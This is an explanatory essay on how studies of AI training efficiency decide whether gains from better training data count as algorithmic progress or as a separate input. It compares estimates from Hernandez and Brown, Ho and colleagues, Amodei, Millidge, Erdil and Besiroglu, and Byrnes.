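# Algorithms, data or compute: how AI efficiency studies decide what counts as which

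## How AI training efficiency is counted

AI training efficiency is the amount of capability that developers get out of a given amount of computation. Researchers usually split the rapid improvement in AI systems since about 2012 into two parts. Developers used more computation for training, and they also learned to get more out of each unit of it. Most researchers call the second part algorithmic progress. Much of it comes from better training data, and researchers disagree about whether to count that as algorithms or as an input in its own right. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects forecasts, because forecasters often model computation and algorithmic progress as separate trends.

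Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a long first stage called pretraining, developers train the model on text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each token, the model predicts the next one, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material, such as worked answers or tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

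### Compute and the curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP. If engineers keep the chips busier, the run ends sooner and costs less money, but its FLOP count does not change.

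More compute gives a better model. When capability is plotted against compute, on a scale where each step multiplies compute by ten, models of the same kind at different sizes fall close to a rising line. The slope can be shallow. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces measurements in which a language model's prediction error falls as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the error.

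Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in its newsletter *Gradient Updates* that a useful change to how a model learns shifts the curve to the left. Developers then reach the same capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. People at AI companies tend to call this a "compute multiplier". In an example reproduced in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that with a multiplier of 2, a developer gets 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million.

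Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They calculated how much compute newer image classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For each one, they multiplied the operations per image, the images per pass through the training set and the number of passes. By 2019, the most efficient classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes and each pass took half as much compute.

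In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) add an improvement to an ordinary model with training compute C and record the higher performance at the same C. They then estimate C′, the training compute the ordinary model would need to match that performance without the improvement. The gain is C′/C, so if the ordinary model would need five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

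An efficiency gain can be measured at the old model's performance level or at the new one's. The two measurements agree only if the models' curves of performance against compute run parallel, and sometimes they do not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. On Epoch AI's reading of the paper's curves, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, so giving a single number requires choosing a scale. The choice of performance level can matter just as much. In one set of image-recognition results discussed in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, the estimated time for the required compute to halve varied about tenfold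 between performance levels.

Most studies express efficiency as a single multiplier so that it can be combined with growth in compute. The multiplier is the compute-equivalent gain over a reference recipe, where a recipe is the architecture, optimizer, settings and procedure of training. Multiplying training compute by this gain gives effective compute, the amount of compute the reference recipe would have needed to produce the same result. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. For language models from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about a million-fold from compute and 22,000-fold from efficiency, or 22-billion-fold in all. They extrapolated the 22,000 from a fitted trend in which the compute needed for a given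 performance halves about every eight months, and they say that no gain of that size appears in their data.

### What is left over

Researchers measure the two factors in that product differently. They can count training compute, or at least estimate it from a model's size and the length of its training text, but they have no unit for counting ideas. So they take the total improvement, account for compute, and attribute the remainder, called a residual, to ideas.

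Anything that makes a model better at fixed compute ends up in the residual, whether it is a new architecture, a cleaner corpus or a more lenient way of running the test. Ho and colleagues' method measures how far the need for training text has fallen, but they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish better text from algorithms that learn more from the same text.

Differences in training data hardly mattered in the AlexNet comparison, because the classifiers all learned from the same photographs. Language models have no common training set, and their developers change the data along with everything else. A study that measures only compute and results therefore captures the combined effect of all these changes.

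How much of the data effect a study captures depends on its yardstick, and two are in common use. One is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a given text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 27 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest described in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, race to bring a small model to about this perplexity on a fixed sample of web text. Ho and colleagues used perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection, the Penn Treebank. Researchers have tested models on these texts for many years, so models can be compared over a long period.

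Performance on a fixed text is a poor measure of improvements in data, though, because a model can do well by having trained on similar text without being more capable. The experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's website, deliberately varied the training corpus, so the experimenters scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of a fixed text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also suggests that expert-written and other improved data raises performance on benchmarks and in applications, but probably not on perplexity.

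Benchmark scores, the other measure, come from fixed sets of questions or tasks. They are closer to what people want from a model, but a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduced the scores.

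Benchmarks can mislead because developers can choose training data to suit them. Davidson and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained further on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. The gain was about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. Both figures are correct, but they don't measure the gain in general capability. A study that used only mathematics tests would report very fast progress.

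### A worked example

Suppose training with an old recipe on an old corpus takes 8 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain benchmark score. A new recipe on a new corpus reaches the same score with 1 × 10²² FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 8.

In between, the developers adopted a new optimizer, the rule that sets how far to adjust each parameter at each step, and filtered poor documents out of the corpus. Separate tests show that the optimizer alone gave a factor of 2 and the filtering alone a factor of 4. If the factors multiply, they account for the whole 8-fold gain. Algorithms improved 8-fold if filtering counts as an algorithmic change, and 2-fold if it counts as a change in data.

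In this example, the new run used 10²² FLOP and did the work of 8 × 10²², with a factor of 2 coming from the optimizer and a factor of 4 from the corpus. The algorithmic gain is 8 if "algorithms" means everything except compute. It is 2 if the word means the methods by which a model learns from whatever text it gets, and the factor of 4 then counts as data. The measurements fit both definitions, and effective compute is the same under either. But the 8-fold gain is three doublings, and two of them came from the corpus, so the definition determines how two thirds of the progress is classified. "Software progress" is a safer name for the whole 8-fold gain because it covers every gain at fixed compute, and "algorithmic progress" can then refer to the factor of 2 alone.

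Multiplying the factors is a simplification, because real improvements can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes one at a time and then together. The combined gain was 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Those changes were to the training recipe and not the corpus, but gains from a corpus could overlap with others in the same way. If the optimizer alone gave a gain of 2 and the filtered corpus alone gave 4, but the two together gave only 6, the corpus would add a factor of 4 for a developer who adopted it first and 3 for one who already had the optimizer. There would then be no single correct way to split the gain between them, even with an agreed definition of "algorithm".

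The measured gain also depends on the metric. If the developers used perplexity on a fixed text, the measured gain from the filtered corpus might be much less than a factor of 4, and they would report a smaller total gain for the same work.

### The items in dispute

People classify filtering, like several other kinds of work on data, in different ways. A filtering classifier is a small trained model that scores documents so developers can train on only the better ones. Of the 25 versions of a training corpus in *DataDecide* (2025), some keep only the top 3% of scored documents and others keep the top 20%.

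A data mixture is the set of proportions in which developers combine sources such as web text, code and mathematics. They can optimize it by training small models on many mixtures and fitting a regression to predict how an untried one would perform, a method outlined in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, reports that the developers' new selection and mixture of data beat their previous one on every group of benchmarks in a test on a smaller model with the same number of training tokens.

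Human-labeled data consists of questions, answers and worked reasoning that people, often doctors or people with PhDs, write or grade for training. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers.

Data engineering labor is the work of collecting text, extracting it from web pages, removing duplicates and testing which version of a corpus trains the better model. Much of this resembles ordinary research, with hypotheses and experiments, but it produces a dataset.

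Synthetic data is training data that a model generates, often a larger model than the one being trained. Epoch AI points out that the usual count covers only the smaller model's training run, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from the larger model's uncounted compute.

On one view, everything except compute counts as algorithmic progress, because people had to invent the methods that produce a better corpus, and a better corpus gives the same capability for less compute. The answer in the worked example is then 8. On the other view, data is an input alongside compute and algorithms, with its own costs and limits. The answer is then 2, and the gain from the better corpus should be counted separately.

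## The view that everything except compute is algorithmic progress

### The case for a single number

People who combine every gain except compute into one figure usually want to know how much compute a given capability requires. For that purpose, an eightfold reduction counts the same whether the developer changed the optimizer, removed bad documents from the training data, or did both.

Anyone trying to work out who can build which AI systems needs this figure, as Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. If efficiency improves quickly, leading developers could build very capable systems with much less compute than today's methods need, and others could follow soon after. In his example, the best models become good enough to help novices develop bioweapons, and shortly afterwards the novices have enough compute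 to train such models themselves. Someone worried about that has little reason to care whether an efficiency gain of a given size came from the architecture or the training corpus, except that novices might find a private corpus harder to copy than a published idea.

Older fields of computer science measure algorithms in much the same way, and Hernandez and Brown took their approach from them. For a problem such as sorting a list, researchers judge an algorithm mainly by how much more computation it needs as the list gets longer. Hernandez and Brown also cite commercial software for mixed-integer programming, a type of planning problem. On a set of 1,892 such problems, with the hardware held fixed, all the vendors' changes together doubled the software's speed about every 13 months over 21 years.

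The comparison is imperfect, because a sorting program is given the list it must sort, whereas a developer chooses a language model's training text so that the model will do well on other tasks. On the single-number view, this is a reason to count the text as part of the method, because choosing it is one of the ways a developer reaches the target with less compute. An opponent would say that the text is more like a raw material.

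Supporters also point out that much of what people call data is produced by programs. In the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one commenter notes that FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, "was algorithmically filtered", since nobody could have picked the pages by hand. Another cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go using only games against itself as training data. Hardly anyone would describe its success as an improvement in data.

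The results in Hernandez and Brown fit this argument, even though the paper names data as a separate factor in AI progress. Besides its image recognition results, it reports an eightfold saving in compute from AlphaGo Zero to its successor AlphaZero, about a year later, and counts all of it as algorithmic efficiency. Both programs generated their own training games. Data that a learning procedure produces as it runs is about the clearest case the single-number view has for counting data as algorithmic progress.

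The commenter who brought up AlphaGo Zero also argues that data and algorithms can produce a gain jointly. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, on tasks that a program can check. These tasks were useless for training until someone invented a method that could learn from them, and the method can't work without tasks. Researchers who count data separately have to decide how much of the joint gain to credit to it, which they can avoid by reporting one total for everything except compute.

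The argument that data counts as algorithmic progress because it comes from algorithms works well for filters and self-play, but much less well for a doctor's written answers, which a company paid for and no algorithm produced. Those answers still reduce the compute needed for a given score, so I think the view has to rest mainly on compute savings.

The combined effect of data and methods is also much easier to measure than either alone. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed four facts about each model: its perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. Even so, only about 60% of the more than 400 models they collected had all four. Separating data from methods requires training the same recipe on different corpora, which outsiders can rarely do at the scale of a commercial model.

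### What the published studies do with data

Hernandez and Brown (2020) wanted to measure algorithmic improvement alone. They fixed the training data, a collection of labeled photographs called ImageNet, and the target, which was to have the right label among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They found that the compute needed to reach this target fell 44-fold over seven years, which amounts to a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. They credit design changes that leave the photographs unchanged, such as normalizing the signals inside the network and sizing it properly for the task.

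They use the phrase "data efficiency" only for the drop in the number of passes through the photographs. That drop came from training methods that got more out of the same photographs.

To multiply efficiency by compute, Hernandez and Brown have to define what it means to scale up an old model. They include the extra parameters, some tuning and "the additional data required to avoid overfitting", which keeps a bigger model from merely memorizing its examples. They therefore count a larger quantity of data as part of compute. The language-model studies do something similar, since training compute already depends on the number of tokens. How to classify data quality remains in dispute.

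Davidson and colleagues (2023) sort enhancements made to a model after its initial training into five types: giving the model tools, prompting it better, wrapping it in a program that organizes its work (scaffolding), choosing among several of its answers, and generating data for further training. They measure every type in the same unit, the compute-equivalent gain, so a generated dataset and a clever prompt appear on one scale. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5-fold, and some more than 20-fold, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and their figures describe single techniques, so they don't give a yearly rate.

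In their 2024 paper on language models, Ho and colleagues held only the target perplexity fixed. They found that the compute needed to reach it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a gain of roughly 3× a year. This figure combines the effects of better training text and better training methods. It covers only pretraining, because they left out improvements to fine-tuning and prompting.

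Two studies from 2025 used newer models and benchmark results. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, used a method that Ho's essay for Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph". The analyst picks a narrow band of capability, finds the models that reached it at different dates, and measures how fast their compute use fell. Scher's median estimate is 16× a year, and his overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

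The method is noisy because few models fall within any one band. In an extreme case given by Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The method's plausible estimates come from the same calculation as this implausible one.

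In the other 2025 study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues placed models on a combined benchmark scale, built without assumptions about how capability grows with time or compute. They found efficiency improving faster than earlier work had, though their results were broadly consistent with it. Ho's later essay gives three estimates, all of which include gains from data: 6× a year from their main approach, 20× from an alternative statistical fit, and about 10× from a more direct comparison of models.

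Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another, usually larger model, complicate this accounting because the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute. Ho adds in his essay for Epoch AI that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. But if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation won't give a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP a better model than already exists, although effective compute implies that it would. Some of the studies he surveys therefore try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. They still find very fast rates of progress, which gives Ho some reason to doubt that such data explains all of it.

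Leaving out distilled models is sensible, but it departs from the strict single-number view. It excludes some gains at fixed compute because of where the training data came from.

| Study | Yardstick | What is held fixed | Where data lands | Rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training photographs and target accuracy | Quality never changes; extra quantity counts with compute | 44× in seven years, about 1.7× a year |
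| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | Benchmarks suited to each technique | Training compute of the original model | Inside the gain, as one of five types of enhancement | Usually 5× to 30× per technique; no yearly rate; post-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Perplexity on Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank | Level of perplexity | Inside the gain, mixed with methods | About 3× a year; pretraining |
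| Scher, 2025 | Benchmark performance | Narrow band of capability | Inside the gain, mixed with methods | Median 16× a year, overall guess 20×; mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined scale of benchmarks | Capability on that scale | Inside the gain, mixed with methods | 6× a year by the main approach; mostly pretraining |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI, 2026 | Capability in general, judged from earlier studies | Level of capability | Inside the gain by definition | About 10× a year; all training |

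### From 3× to 10×, and a change of name

The last row is Ho's personal best guess. In the essay for Epoch AI, he puts progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, counting all training compute, and he admits he might give a different number on another day. The older 3× is a statistical fit to perplexity in pretraining, with data that ends in 2023. The 10× also includes post-training, where developers have recently made large gains, and is based mostly on benchmarks. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that progress has tripled in speed.

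The older figure is uncertain too. The NeurIPS conference version of Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a range of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or about 64× to 1.5× a year. The 10× is well within that range.

Evidence on post-training is thin because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Ho's table for Epoch AI includes an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. It also includes a figure of 3× a year from Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic calls informal and does not explain. Ho supports the broader claim that efficiency improves several-fold each year with a simpler comparison. The small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with about the same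 training compute. From this he calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

Differences between companies add more uncertainty. Ho concedes that one of his papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Some have better algorithms and data than others, and Parker Whitfill, an economist who has also estimated the rate, argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. These differences are a problem for a single total, because a private dataset raises only its owner's efficiency.

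The 10× estimate also made Ho doubt the term "algorithmic progress", which he had used himself. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough for that. He concludes that most of the gain probably comes from better data, and another important part from a few changes whose advantage grows with scale. He therefore calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" and prefers "software progress", which he defines as needing less training compute because of better algorithms or data.

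Epoch AI, where Ho works, uses similar language. Its page *AI software progress* lists algorithms, data quality and training techniques together as sources of compute efficiency gains that are "often called algorithmic progress". Gundlach and colleagues keep the older vocabulary and count everything except compute as part of the training algorithm. All of these researchers measure a total. Ho has given up only the claim that this total shows how fast algorithms improve, and the argument from cost does not depend on that claim.

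### Whether the 3× includes data

The older 3× estimate was published under the older name, and people disagree about what it includes. In the limitations section of their preprint, Ho and colleagues write that their measured savings "pertain to both algorithmic improvements and data quality improvements", and they leave the split to future research. In the introduction, they mention training on textbook-like examples and pruning poor data as ways to train on much smaller datasets.

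Ho and colleagues were less clear about this elsewhere. On Epoch AI's website, they introduce algorithmic progress as "better model architectures, optimizers, and other algorithmic innovations" that cut the compute required, and do not mention data. In the conference version of the paper, they reduce the limitation to a remark that their model cannot separate better data from better algorithms, and they drop the passage on textbooks and pruning from the introduction. A reader could easily conclude that the 3× figure describes only architectures and optimizers.

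Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks data makes up little of the 3×, despite the caveat in the limitations section. His reason is that the 3× is measured by perplexity on a fixed text, which he argues in reply to a commenter is "only slightly helped by training data improvements". For example, adding many more worked mathematics solutions to a corpus might greatly raise a model's exam scores, but it would do little to help the model predict the next word in an encyclopedia article about a river.

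Both can be right, because Ho and colleagues describe what their method cannot rule out, while Byrnes judges how large the effect is. His argument is strongest for data aimed at particular skills. It is weaker for general changes to a corpus, because text that resembles Wikipedia more closely should lower perplexity on Wikipedia, whether or not the model becomes more useful. The timing also gives his argument some support. The three works that the preprint cites on textbooks and pruning date from 2022 and 2023, at the end of the period, so those techniques cannot have driven a trend that began in 2012. However, developers were already choosing and cleaning their text in simpler ways before 2022.

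One result in the conference version might seem to refute this view. Ho and colleagues split the fall in perplexity between pairs of models into the parts due to more parameters, more text, better use of parameters and better use of text. Better use of parameters was almost always assigned a share of zero, so practically all of the efficiency gain fell under better use of text, or "data efficiency". Data efficiency accounted for 21.7% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to Gopher, a large 2021 model from DeepMind.

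A gain in data efficiency doesn't necessarily reflect better data, because a transformer that learns more than an older network from identical text also scores as more data-efficient. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho says the split is consistent with data having produced most of the gain. He calls this weak evidence, because the intervals are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters.

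*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates algorithmic progress at around 1.6× a year from the NanoGPT speedrun, with data and model size both fixed. Hernandez and Brown found about 1.7× for image classifiers, also on fixed data. The two figures come from different tasks and periods, so the agreement may be luck. Both are below 3×, as expected if the 3× includes something besides methods, but some of the gap could come from the transformer's growing advantage at larger scale, which is Byrnes's main explanation for the 3×.

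The benchmark studies find higher rates, of 6× a year and more. This is what we would expect if, as Byrnes believes, better data raises benchmark scores but barely affects perplexity. But those studies also include some post-training gains, and developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The estimates' intervals also overlap so much that we can't learn anything about data's share by subtracting one rate from another.

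So the 3× includes whatever part of better data shows up in perplexity, and nobody has measured how much that is. The figure is too broad to be the rate at which methods alone improved, and too narrow for someone who wants the total cost of a capability, because perplexity misses much of what better data does.

### What Amodei's compute multipliers contain

A similar argument concerns Dario Amodei's guess that the curve now shifts by about 4× a year. Byrnes at first found the number baffling. Amodei had worked mainly on transformers for at least seven years, and 4× a year over seven years is about 16,000×, far more than Byrnes can find in architectures and optimizers. Byrnes estimates that all such improvements since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, probably amount to less than 10×. He considered whether Amodei might be counting some improvements in data, such as expert-written examples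 or distillation, but decided that the wording didn't sound that way.

One commenter objected that Amodei was estimating today's rate and had not claimed 4× for all seven years. Byrnes softened his text slightly but still thinks Amodei's remarks imply at least 3,000× in total. The commenter who raised FineWeb-Edu objected that they had always taken compute multipliers to include data, and quoted the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who lists better training datasets among the sources of these multipliers.

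Amodei's wording fits Byrnes's reading better. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei gives two examples of an idea that shifts the curve: a change to the model's architecture, and a way of running the model more efficiently on its hardware. He adds that new generations of hardware also shift it. He doesn't mention data. He treats reinforcement learning separately, as a change in what developers are scaling up, so the 4× excludes any gains from training on automatically checked tasks.

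The history of the number supports the same conclusion. Amodei starts from a paper his team published in 2020, which put the shift at about 1.68× a year. That is a doubling every 16 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown reported, so the paper is almost certainly theirs. It used the same training photographs throughout. Amodei then says that progress has probably sped up, that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware, and that today's number is maybe 4×.

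Amodei applies the 4× to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose low training cost had caused a stir. He judged it close in performance to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall 4× a year, he reasons, a model released that much later should be about 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. DeepSeek-V3 was also somewhat worse, by a factor he puts at 2, so a training cost about 8 times lower would be "totally normal". This compares finished models from different companies, which do not train on the same corpus. If DeepSeek had better text than the American companies had used a year earlier, the cost difference includes the saving from that text, and so must the 4× trend used to explain it.

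His figure is also a rate of reduction in dollar cost and includes gains from better hardware, while Ho and colleagues count operations. Byrnes suspects that some of this leads to double counting. In his example, a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back up to 60%. The company could call that a 1.5× multiplier, but an outsider would see only more compute at the usual 60%. Anyone who multiplied the 4× by growth in compute would then count the same gain twice.

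The 3× and the 4× are estimates of different quantities, although people have quoted them side by side as if they confirmed each other. The 3× is based on the number of operations needed to reach a fixed perplexity, and it includes an unknown contribution from data quality. The 4× is a guess about cost in dollars that includes the effects of hardware and, at least in the DeepSeek comparison, data.

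## The view that data is a separate input

People could stop arguing over what the 3× and the 4× contain if researchers reported gains from data separately. Beren Millidge argued for this in his 2025 essay. He wants forecasters to model AI progress with separate terms for compute, algorithms and data. Many forecasters use only compute and a remainder, and he thinks calling the remainder "algorithmic" gives a false impression of what drove progress in the preceding three years or so.

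### Millidge's argument

Millidge can name few new algorithms that made a large difference. The main one is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and even that depends heavily on having the right tasks. The others on his list, such as the newer optimizer Muon, made less difference. He thinks better data had a far larger effect than most of these algorithms. He uses "better data" to mean text closer to the tasks developers want a model to perform or, as he puts it cynically, closer to the benchmarks.

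Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He thinks that closing the gap with an unlimited supply of the kind of text Llama 2 was trained on would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all aimed at doing well on benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to an equally able child who has had no schooling and so gets a lower mark. Llama 2 probably still knows more about things that nobody tests for, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

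The comparison is a good reason to doubt that architecture explains the gap, but it doesn't isolate data quality. Qwen3's datasets were also bigger, as Millidge says, and training a model of a given size on more tokens takes more compute. Qwen3 also came out after developers had adopted the reinforcement learning that he counts as the biggest algorithmic advance. So compute and algorithms each account for some of the gap.

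He suspects that gains from better data often go unnoticed because nobody trains an equally large model on worse data for comparison. He expects that a model of GPT-4's size, trained on as much text as GPT-4 but of GPT-3's quality, would have been substantially worse on every benchmark. Without such a model, people credit scale with some of the improvement that came from better text.

Millidge also points to AI companies' spending on expert-written data, which is large, though well below their spending on compute. He still thinks algorithms matter. He says that from 2022 to 2024 developers scaled up and improved their data while the core methods stayed much the same, but that lately they have been changing architectures and optimizers more.

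He bases these claims on his experience in the field. He is "fairly sure" of them, but calls the argument "theoretically just vibes" because he presents no detailed evidence. He proposed testing this by training old and new recipes on old and new corpora, and said he would bet heavily on the data.

Even so, Ho considers it the best argument he knows of for data's importance. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he adds that models improved over the previous year although training compute barely grew. If the gains came mainly from a few methods whose advantage increases with scale, progress should have slowed when scaling did. Better data explains the continued progress more easily, though Ho isn't convinced that data alone can account for all the gains.

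### The replies on LessWrong

In a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI forecasts, one commenter imagined someone announcing that most algorithmic progress is data progress and being told, "Yep. Still counts though." On this view, Millidge may be right about where the gains came from, but the models are equally good either way.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks gains from data are less real, but a weaker answer to the proposal for a third term. The same commenter says AI companies find a valuable skill that models lack, build training data for it, and include the data in the next big run. The commenter then asks how much it would cost to do this for every major job, as companies now do for mathematics and coding. Nobody can estimate that cost with a model in which data has no cost of its own.

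The person who had shared the essay cited the paper by Gundlach and colleagues in support, but several other commenters replied that the paper did not support it. Gundlach and colleagues could attribute a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023 to specific changes in method, mostly ones that help more at larger scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000×, which is about 3.2 times as large. The difference might come from data selection, better tokenizers or many small innovations. A hasty reader could conclude that data contributed at most a factor of 3 in eleven years.

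The commenter who quoted these figures also explained that that conclusion doesn't follow, because both totals are based on how well models predict text, a measure that better data may barely change. One of Gundlach's coauthors joined the discussion to say that they don't claim data fills the gap, and that their figures aren't about capabilities in general. The coauthor thinks many specific changes have produced many specific differences in capability, and that these are hard to add up in a single unit.

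The person who had shared the essay corrected their reading of the paper and later wrote that the title "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress" was too strong. They still think data explains a substantial amount of the progress, but would now put more weight on compute.

### A study with a data term

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated separately how much compute, data and algorithms contributed to improvement across about a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They fitted a formula to the published accuracy, date, training compute and number of training images of each model, and trained no models themselves.

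The formula treats accuracy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C is the effective compute budget and D is the effective data budget, both on a logarithmic scale. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, rising steeply at first for a small budget and then flattening out. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage of either limits the result, and a developer with plenty of compute and few images gets little from more compute. Each budget grows with the physical input and also with the calendar year:

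C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and images are given as multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012 (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images). The year terms stand for algorithmic progress, meaning whatever made later models better when compute and the number of images stayed the same.

For AlexNet's inputs in 2012, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 61%. With ten times the compute it predicts 66%, but with ten times the images it predicts only 62%. With AlexNet's original compute and images but a date five years later, it predicts 73%.

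Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to divide an improvement among the three causes. In the earlier example of an optimizer and a filtered corpus with overlapping gains, the optimizer gets credit for a factor of 2 and the corpus for 3 if the optimizer comes first. If the corpus comes first, the factors are 1.5 and 4. The Shapley method averages over every possible order of adoption, two here and six with three causes. Because the gains multiply, the average uses a logarithmic scale. It comes to about 1.7 for the optimizer and 3.5 for the corpus, which multiply to the combined gain of 6.

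The method's shares always add up, and it favours no particular order. But it can divide credit only among the causes the analyst has named, and it needs a result for every combination of them. Nobody had trained, say, a 2012 design with a 2021 budget, so Erdil and Besiroglu took those results from their fitted formula, and the accuracy of their shares depends on the accuracy of that formula.

| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
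|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | No change |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered most in the early years and compute mattered more later. Epoch AI summarised the overall result as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

They also divided the algorithmic share into methods that get more from the same compute, which appear in the year term of C, and methods that get more from the same images, which appear in the year term of D. Depending on the pair of models, the compute-saving methods explained between four and eleven times as much of the improvement as the data-saving methods. The year term for data was so small that it could have been zero. They estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, with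 a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months.

The data figures are the least reliable part of the study because it included too few models to estimate the effect of data precisely. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to resampled versions of their dataset without further constraints, the data terms took unrealistic values about 5% of the time. They added mild assumptions about the likely size of each term to prevent this.

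A bigger problem with citing the 10% in the present debate is that the study measures data by counting images. Suppose developers across the field learned over several years to remove mislabeled photographs, and their classifiers became more accurate as a result. The number of images would not have increased, so the formula would attribute the improvement to the passage of time, and therefore to algorithms. If cleaning had also halved the number of images, the formula would attribute more than the whole gain to algorithms, because accuracy rose while the amount of data fell.

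Erdil and Besiroglu show that a three-way split is possible, but their third term is data quantity. Millidge's argument is about data quality, which they classify the same way the language-model studies do.

### Byrnes's five categories

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes instead sorts the innovations themselves into five categories, one of them for data.

The category closest to the usual meaning of "algorithm" covers the core learning method, including the architecture and the optimizer. His estimate of less than 10× since 2018, excluding the transformer, covers only this category. He builds it from a few guesses. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, gave perhaps 2× to 3×. Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined gave less than 1.5× together, and he allows another 2× for tricks they didn't examine.

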